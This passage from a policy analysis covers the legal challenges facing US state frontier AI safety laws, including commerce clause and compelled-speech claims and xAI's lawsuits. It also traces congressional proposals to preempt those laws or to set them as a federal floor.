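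The dispute over benefits is harder to settle with numbers. The investors argue that safety protocols and audits are unlikely to make anyone safer, so almost any burden is excessive. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, replies that this is a policy judgment and that New York's legislature was entitled to reach a different one. Bullock expects the frontier laws to survive a commerce clause challenge. An essay on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, takes a middle position. It argues that the costs a state imposes on outsiders are often justified, and that courts should step in only when those costs clearly exceed the benefits to people inside the state.

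Bullock's argument is the stronger one when applied to the laws as they stand. A judge would need to be very sure that a safety measure was useless to strike it down on this ground, and there is too little evidence about these measures for that. The laws also demand little of developers, which disappoints safety advocates but helps the laws in court. The stricter law that Newsom has recommended for California would be easier to challenge, especially a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model, since that could take the model away from users in every state.

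If Trump's Justice Department argues that a state has burdened the national market, it will be repeating an argument made under President Biden. The department joined the oral argument in *Ross* on the farmers' side and lost.

Congress could remove the doubt by authorizing the state laws. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* notes the irony that the commerce clause might displace the laws Congress chose to protect when it dropped the 2025 moratorium. But courts require Congress to be unmistakably clear when it permits states to burden interstate commerce, and voting down a moratorium doesn't meet that standard.

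### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts government orders to speak as well as orders to stay silent, and much of SB 53 consists of orders to publish. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result of a challenge can depend on which standard of review the judge chooses.

| Standard | When judges use it | What the state must show |
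|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass |

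The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say in the advertisement that those clients might still owe court costs. For decades afterwards, judges usually applied this standard when a state made businesses disclose facts.

The *Zauderer* standard became harder to rely on after *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required pregnancy centers that oppose abortion to post notices, some of which described state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that the standard did not apply, because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

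Companies could now argue that a required statement was accurate but controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories the state had chosen. The judges suggested that California could make a company disclose its existing policies, but this law made companies take positions on politically charged topics.

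The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that required online services to assess the risks they posed to children, because it made businesses "opine on" those risks. Courts can treat a topic as controversial even if it doesn't divide voters. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from cell phones, but courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

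That makes a law about catastrophic AI risk harder to defend, because experts disagree about this risk at least as widely as they do about glyphosate, and politicians have taken sides. Bullock reports that a leaked draft of Trump's order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk as "purely speculative suspicion". The final version dropped the passage, but a company could still cite the draft as proof that the risk is controversial.

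A lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish general summaries of their training data, is testing these arguments. xAI sued as the law took effect in January 2026. Besides its speech claim, the company argued that the law would take its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). That claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

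In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, noting that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether California had required more disclosure than necessary, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

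The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could undermine transparency laws already in force.

A ruling on climate disclosures may be a better guide to how courts would treat SB 53. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Reporting on future climate risk requires companies to make predictions, rather than measure something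 like the fuel they burn.

SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's intended uses and restrictions are facts about a product that customers can buy. The framework describes the developer's own policies, which *X Corp.* suggests a state may require a company to disclose. But a developer that thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown must still explain how it assesses catastrophic risk as the state defines it. The summary of risk assessments in each transparency report looks most like the climate-risk and child-safety reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

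Keeping the reports to Cal OES confidential would not fully protect the reporting requirement in court, because the blocked child-safety assessments would also have gone to state officials rather than to the public. The summaries on internal use concern models that no customer can buy, so California would struggle to argue that they are commercial speech.

Illinois faces an extra problem because it makes a company publish an outside auditor's findings about where the company fell short. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's own message. The duty to undergo the audit is easier to defend because it regulates what a company does, and the same is true of SB 53's whistleblower protection and its duty to follow a framework.

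Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, so a First Amendment challenge would depend on whether these disclosures are necessary for it. Illinois and California could argue that nobody can check a private safety promise without seeing it. A company could reply that a confidential inspection would serve the same purpose while compelling less speech. No court has weighed these arguments, but the public disclosures seem at greater risk under the First Amendment than under the commerce clause.

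### Why an executive order is not enough

Trump's December 2025 order did not cancel any state law. A president can tell federal officials what to do, but a state's law can be displaced only by the Constitution, a valid federal statute, or a regulation from a federal agency that Congress has given the necessary authority.

The order tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, presumably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) finds no statute that lets the FCC do this. Congress gave the commission power over telecommunications and information services, and under current precedent AI systems are neither. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, also called the attempt futile.

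In the order, Trump also asks the Federal Trade Commission to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts some state AI laws. This request seems aimed at laws on algorithmic discrimination, which he says force models to give false answers. A policy statement from the commission generally can't preempt state laws by itself, though a company could cite it in court.

### What the Justice Department has done

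Lawsuits are the order's most direct threat to state laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced the AI Litigation Task Force that the order had called for. The task force can argue that a state law violates the commerce clause, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. Bullock expected it to have few good targets, because companies could already sue over any costly law that was plainly invalid, and as of December 2025 none had challenged the best-known state AI laws.

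Since then, xAI has led the litigation. On 9 April 2026, it sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes six constitutional claims, based mainly on free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department later filed against the law too. By July, Colorado had repealed it, but it remained at the center of the administration's campaign against state AI laws (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

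xAI argued that developing an AI model is itself an "expressive act", and that Colorado was therefore interfering with speech by forcing changes to training data and instructions. SB 53 requires no such changes. But if courts accepted the argument, a state that required particular safeguards in a model would have to defend them under the First Amendment, even if the law didn't require developers to publish anything.

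xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that create fake nude images of people, with penalties of up to $500,000. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

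The judge refused to block Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos, mainly because xAI had waited until days before it took effect, almost three months after it passed, to challenge it. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

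The Minnesota case is a weak guide to how courts would treat the frontier laws, because xAI's claims were only about speech and the ban concerned what users can create. The timing of the case may be more relevant. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a company would find it hard to persuade a judge that it suddenly needed emergency relief. The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so a company has only weeks left to block them before then.

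The threat of lawsuits has not stopped states from regulating AI. Six months after the order, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another AI task force, but its announced job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

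No one has sued over the frontier laws, which is some evidence that they are hard to challenge, though companies may have other reasons to hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 and would look foolish suing over it. The laws have also burdened companies little so far, and a lawsuit over safety rules would be bad publicity. xAI has shown it is willing to sue states, and it may be waiting for the ruling on AB 2013.

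### What a loss would cost

A court that finds one clause of a law unconstitutional usually leaves the rest in force if the rest can work without it. If a court struck down the requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments, a developer could more easily hide bad results. But most leading developers published some safety results before SB 53, and developers would still have to follow a framework.

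The Illinois audit would be a bigger loss, since neither of the other two states requires one. If a court struck down only the duty to publish the auditor's report, Illinois could have the report sent to its attorney general instead. If the court struck down the audit itself, enforcement would again depend mostly on investigations, leaks and whatever companies chose to reveal.

The effect of striking down a whole state law would depend on the state. Without the RAISE Act, New York would lose an office that can write regulations, but California would still require nearly the same documents from developers. If SB 53 were struck down after 1 January 2027, New York would still require the frameworks and reports, though its act does not protect whistleblowers. The overlap that critics call duplicate paperwork would then keep the shared requirements in force. California, New York and Illinois are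 under three different federal appeals courts, so a Ninth Circuit ruling against SB 53 would not bind judges in the other two states.

A Supreme Court ruling could invalidate the same duties in all three states at once. Congress could restore them after a commerce clause ruling, by imposing the duties itself or expressly allowing states to do so, but not after a First Amendment ruling, because the amendment binds the federal government too. A federal law modeled on SB 53, which some advocates hope to win in exchange for preemption, would then be unconstitutional for the same reason.

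Legislators could then regulate conduct instead, for example by requiring tests or security measures, which usually raises fewer speech problems than a duty to publish. Such rules would probably cost developers more, so a state would find it harder to defend them against a claim that they unduly burden interstate commerce. Congress would not face that claim, because the dormant commerce clause restricts only the states.

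## Whether state laws lead to a federal safety law or to preemption

No court has ruled on the state frontier AI laws, so Congress is still the body most likely to displace them, and the only one that could extend their duties nationwide. Critics of the laws predict a backlash in which the industry gets Congress to override the states and gives up little in return. Supporters predict that the laws will stay in force until Congress passes something at least as good. By early December 2026 Congress had done neither, but the proposals before it had changed a lot in eighteen months.

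### Preemption with nothing in exchange

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to keep the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, and two of them negotiated a five-year version, but the deal failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

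The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote is also weak evidence of support for frontier laws, because no state had one yet. Senators were defending laws on subjects their voters knew about, such as children's safety online and the imitation of singers' voices. Frontier laws later benefited from the coalition against the moratorium, though their supporters had been only part of it.

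Newsom signed SB 53 that September. In November House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed his executive order. Besides planning lawsuits, the order told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws that the department considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, except the money for building networks, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state laws, with exemptions for some subjects, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI, but not for catastrophic risk.

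The order came ten weeks after SB 53, which fits the backlash argument. But the White House had already suggested using federal funds against states with burdensome AI rules in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the bill. Despite the threat, Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. New York did weaken its act after the order, but the industry's lobbying is enough to explain that.

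When the White House published its framework for federal legislation in March 2026, two states had frontier AI laws, and Washington's main proposal was still to preempt them and give almost nothing in return. The evidence at that point indicated that the holding-ground argument was failing.

### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer when they released the Great American AI Act for comment as a discussion draft. The 269-page draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

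The draft's frontier rules came largely from the states. Bullock found that parts of the transparency section copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the draft also required outside audits, as Illinois does. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and others, such as California's AB 2013 on training data, as laws it would preempt. Roll Call points out that the draft itself makes no such distinction, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could preempt all three frontier laws.

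Federal rules would have replaced the states' statutes while keeping most of their substance. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could have cost a company $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as one violation. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the scheme with an authorized budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules and asked to see companies' confidential reports.

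The draft would have protected employees less than SB 53 does. Bullock notes that it covered only those who reported a violation of federal law. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

Opposition came quickly. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from the plan. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 were Democrats, 98 were Republicans and one was an independent. The opposition was unusually bipartisan for a dispute about AI, probably because state legislators in both parties dislike losing power to the federal government.

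### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting, intended to prevent a patchwork. The standard covers the core of all three state laws.

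The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes some of its language from state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the one in California's SB 53 with small changes, such as the addition of cyber weapons. Its yearly compliance audit repeats Illinois's conditions on the auditor's competence and financial independence in nearly the same words.

In several places, though, the bill is stricter than the laws it is modeled on. Unlike SB 53, it counts losing control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

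The bill also covers a different set of companies. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in California, so a heavily funded laboratory with modest sales would have the main duties for the first time. A laboratory with no sales would still not have them. Neither would a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, although SB 53 covers such a company if it trains a frontier model.

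Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years would face a further check that no state requires. A licensed outside organization would assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The bill defines adequate measures as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This assessment would go well beyond checking whether a company kept its own promises. A private assessor would have to weigh benefits against a small chance of disaster, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

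One clause could weaken the bill over time. It would let the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

Safety groups preferred this version. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" and called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that it would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. In seven weeks, critics had won narrower preemption without losing the audits, the kind of bargaining that supporters of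 the state laws had predicted.

The bill then stalled in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained.

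### The Senate stalls and the White House signs an accord

Senate leaders were meanwhile discussing a bill that was tougher on both companies and states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports one option that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

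These ideas look more like the laws states rejected than the ones they passed. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, and New York's first RAISE Act would have barred risky releases. A federal law that included those provisions and preempted stricter state laws could have been a good trade for safety advocates, since no state had enacted either provision.

On 10 September the senators seemed a week from introducing a bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana had already said that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing*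 (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy was promoting a narrower bill that would require a company-controlled "kill switch" for AI.

Also on 29 September, company leaders and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The same day, a bill that would have made reviews of advanced models mandatory failed to advance in the Senate.

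On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord isn't law, so it doesn't preempt state laws, but it may affect their value. If the companies do hire auditors on time, they will have them a year before Illinois requires any. A company that found its audit embarrassing could leave the accord, but from 2028 it could not lawfully leave the Illinois scheme.

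Even companies that support state laws may ask Congress for weaker rules. In October, months after Anthropic supported SB 315, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. A company can sincerely favor a state law when there is no federal one and still try to replace it with a federal law that is easier to comply with.

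### From a ceiling to a floor

In the November election, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. On 19 November, Trahan released a revision that would make the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum.

On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties, all of which already exist in state law. It would add an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said it left room for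 Utah and other states to write their own safeguards.

| Proposal | What it shares with state law | What it would displace | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Nothing | Most state AI laws, for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | State laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Never introduced in that form |
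| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The same, with broader incident reporting | State rules on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | A duty of care, as in the vetoed SB 1047 | State AI laws | Talks stalled before the election |
| Trahan's November revision | The FRONTIER Act's main duties | Not stricter state rules | Proposal |
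| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports, transparency | Not stricter state rules | Outline, with the text still to come |

From the top of the table to the bottom, Congress offers more and asks the states to give up less. But none of these proposals is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Even then, a floor will not be easy to pass. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump, who wants a single light standard, can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Republicans also cannot pass a ceiling without Democratic votes. The most likely result for the next two years may be that the state laws stay in place, which is better for people who value the laws themselves than for those who see them as something to trade. In *What the Blue Wave Means for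 AI Policy*, Smith (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, expecting the patchwork to survive the election but also seeing a chance of a federal standard.

### Money against the sponsors

Leicht feared that the industry's political spending would punish people who work on catastrophic risk and shut them out of congressional offices. In November 2025, Leading the Future, the super-PAC that started with $100 million, named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

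A single congressional race is a poor test of whether such spending works, because voters weigh many things besides AI and the advertisements need not mention it. The campaign presumably named one legislator publicly to discourage the others, and by that measure it has done badly. Hochul signed Bores's bill a month later. Illinois legislators passed a stricter one the next year, although they knew its sponsors might be targeted too. Bores himself was still advocating for AI safety in September 2026, when he joined Wiener and Didech in asking developers for a safety pact.

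Some members of Congress are also still open to working on AI safety. Six House members from both parties backed the FRONTIER Act. In December, three more launched a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), though one of them, Beyer, was not new to the subject.

Supporters of AI safeguards also spent money. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for advertisements aimed at Trahan. As Leicht warned, the fight over preemption used money that safety groups could have spent on other work, but those groups still had supporters.

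It is harder to know what the spending prevented, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record, and neither does a senator who drops a clause to avoid a costly primary. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, thinks the money has already worked. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek.

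### Three earlier patchworks

Other state laws have put companies in a similar position, and Congress has responded in different ways.

California's data breach law, which took effect in 2003, required companies to tell residents when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold records to criminals posing as customers. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required a notice. After complaints from other states' attorneys general, it also notified roughly 110,000 people elsewhere. Most states then passed laws of their own, and the last two did so in 2018.

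Those laws differ on deadlines, on what counts as personal data and on whom a company must notify. Businesses have asked Congress for a single rule since 2005, but Congress has passed only narrower ones, such as a 2009 requirement for health records. Business groups wanted a federal standard that states could not exceed, and consumer groups and attorneys general would not accept one weaker than the best state laws. Companies adapted to fifty rules. The differences kept the subject on Congress's agenda for two decades without producing a general law, but the public still received breach notices under the state laws.

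Congress came closer to trading preemption for a strong federal standard on consumer privacy. After California passed its privacy act in 2018, large technology companies that had resisted a federal law began to ask for one that would override the states. State laws also moved Congress to draft a stronger standard, and in 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. It set tighter limits than California's act on what data companies could collect and gave individuals a broader right to sue. But it would have preempted most of California's act, and the wish to protect that act, the strongest state law, helped to defeat the bill. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to bring it to a vote as written. House leaders abandoned a successor in 2024.

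Chemicals are the exception. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made it hard for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals already on the market, and in 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos. States began restricting chemicals themselves, including flame retardants and a plastic ingredient called BPA, and each state had its own list. Chemical manufacturers came to support a stronger federal law, partly to stop those lists from multiplying. Congress passed one in 2016, with a House vote of 403 to 12.

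The new law was clearly stronger. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and judge, without considering cost, whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. In exchange, a federal decision on a chemical generally stops states from adding new restrictions on the same risks, so states mostly lost power one chemical at a time, as the EPA took up each one. Congress left in place state restrictions adopted before April 2016 and California's older law on warning labels.

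Federal action was still slow. The EPA did not finish its first rule for an existing chemical under the new process until 2024, when it banned the one kind of asbestos still imported. Under the law, a federal evaluation can also pause new state restrictions on some chemicals before the EPA reaches a decision. Advocates of a similar trade for AI could tie preemption to federal decisions, as Congress did, but leave out the pause.

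| Subject | Did differing state laws move Congress? | Was the federal result stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-breach notice | To debate, for twenty years | No general law passed |
| Consumer privacy | To draft a serious bill | The 2022 bill was in part, but it failed |
| Chemicals | Yes, by bringing manufacturers to the table | Yes, though slow in practice |

Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, but none ended with Congress preempting strong state laws without replacing them. In two of the three, the states kept regulating.

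The chemicals case also differs from AI in ways that should make supporters cautious. The EPA already existed and had been failing publicly for decades. Manufacturers faced state rules that banned different substances in different products, which is much more expensive than filing similar reports in three states. The frontier laws are so similar that they put little pressure on the companies they cover. Illinois and New York made compliance cheaper by copying California, which gave developers less reason to make concessions for a federal standard.

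### Whether incidents and elections moved Congress instead

A skeptic could accept this chronology but deny that state laws did much to cause it. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and for months the White House and its allies in Congress responded mainly by demanding preemption. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the tone in Washington changed within weeks.

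According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos motivated her to support the June draft. Administration officials had spent months attacking state safety laws, but they changed course too. Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which had no statute written for blocking models, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

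The summer's incidents had a similar effect. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a House bill appeared that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Erin Houchin cited the break-in when introducing the FRONTIER Act that day, and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" in November. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In Hawaii, Senator Brian Schatz argued that Congress should write safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

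Ambitious federal bills also did not depend on a state example. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would set up a federal program to test advanced systems and give Congress evidence for future rules, which is quite different from California's approach.

The election best explains the shift to a floor. Trahan had accepted a ceiling while Republicans controlled Congress, and she dropped it sixteen days after they lost. Public opinion was also pushing toward a floor. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. In June, Axios had predicted that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's compromise.

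This explanation is right about timing, but it leaves two things unexplained. One is the contents of the bills. The proposals that responded most directly to incidents mostly contain emergency powers, such as a kill switch. The bills that define incidents and require published frameworks and yearly audits took those provisions from California and Illinois, in places word for word. Congress could have found similar ideas in the European code or the companies' own documents, but neither contained statutory language that American legislators had already negotiated with the same companies.

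According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that preempted state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Mythos may explain why she agreed, but it can't explain why he wanted preemption. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted audits, minimum standards and daily fines in exchange for limiting the states. State AI laws in general created his demand for preemption, and the frontier laws were a small share of them, so SB 53 and its successors probably did more to shape the wording of the federal offer than to bring it about.

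The timing also weakens the backlash argument, since the push for preemption began before any frontier law existed. After three states had passed such laws, the bills in Congress would have preempted less and done more for safety. The state laws evidently did not prevent that improvement, though they may not have caused it.
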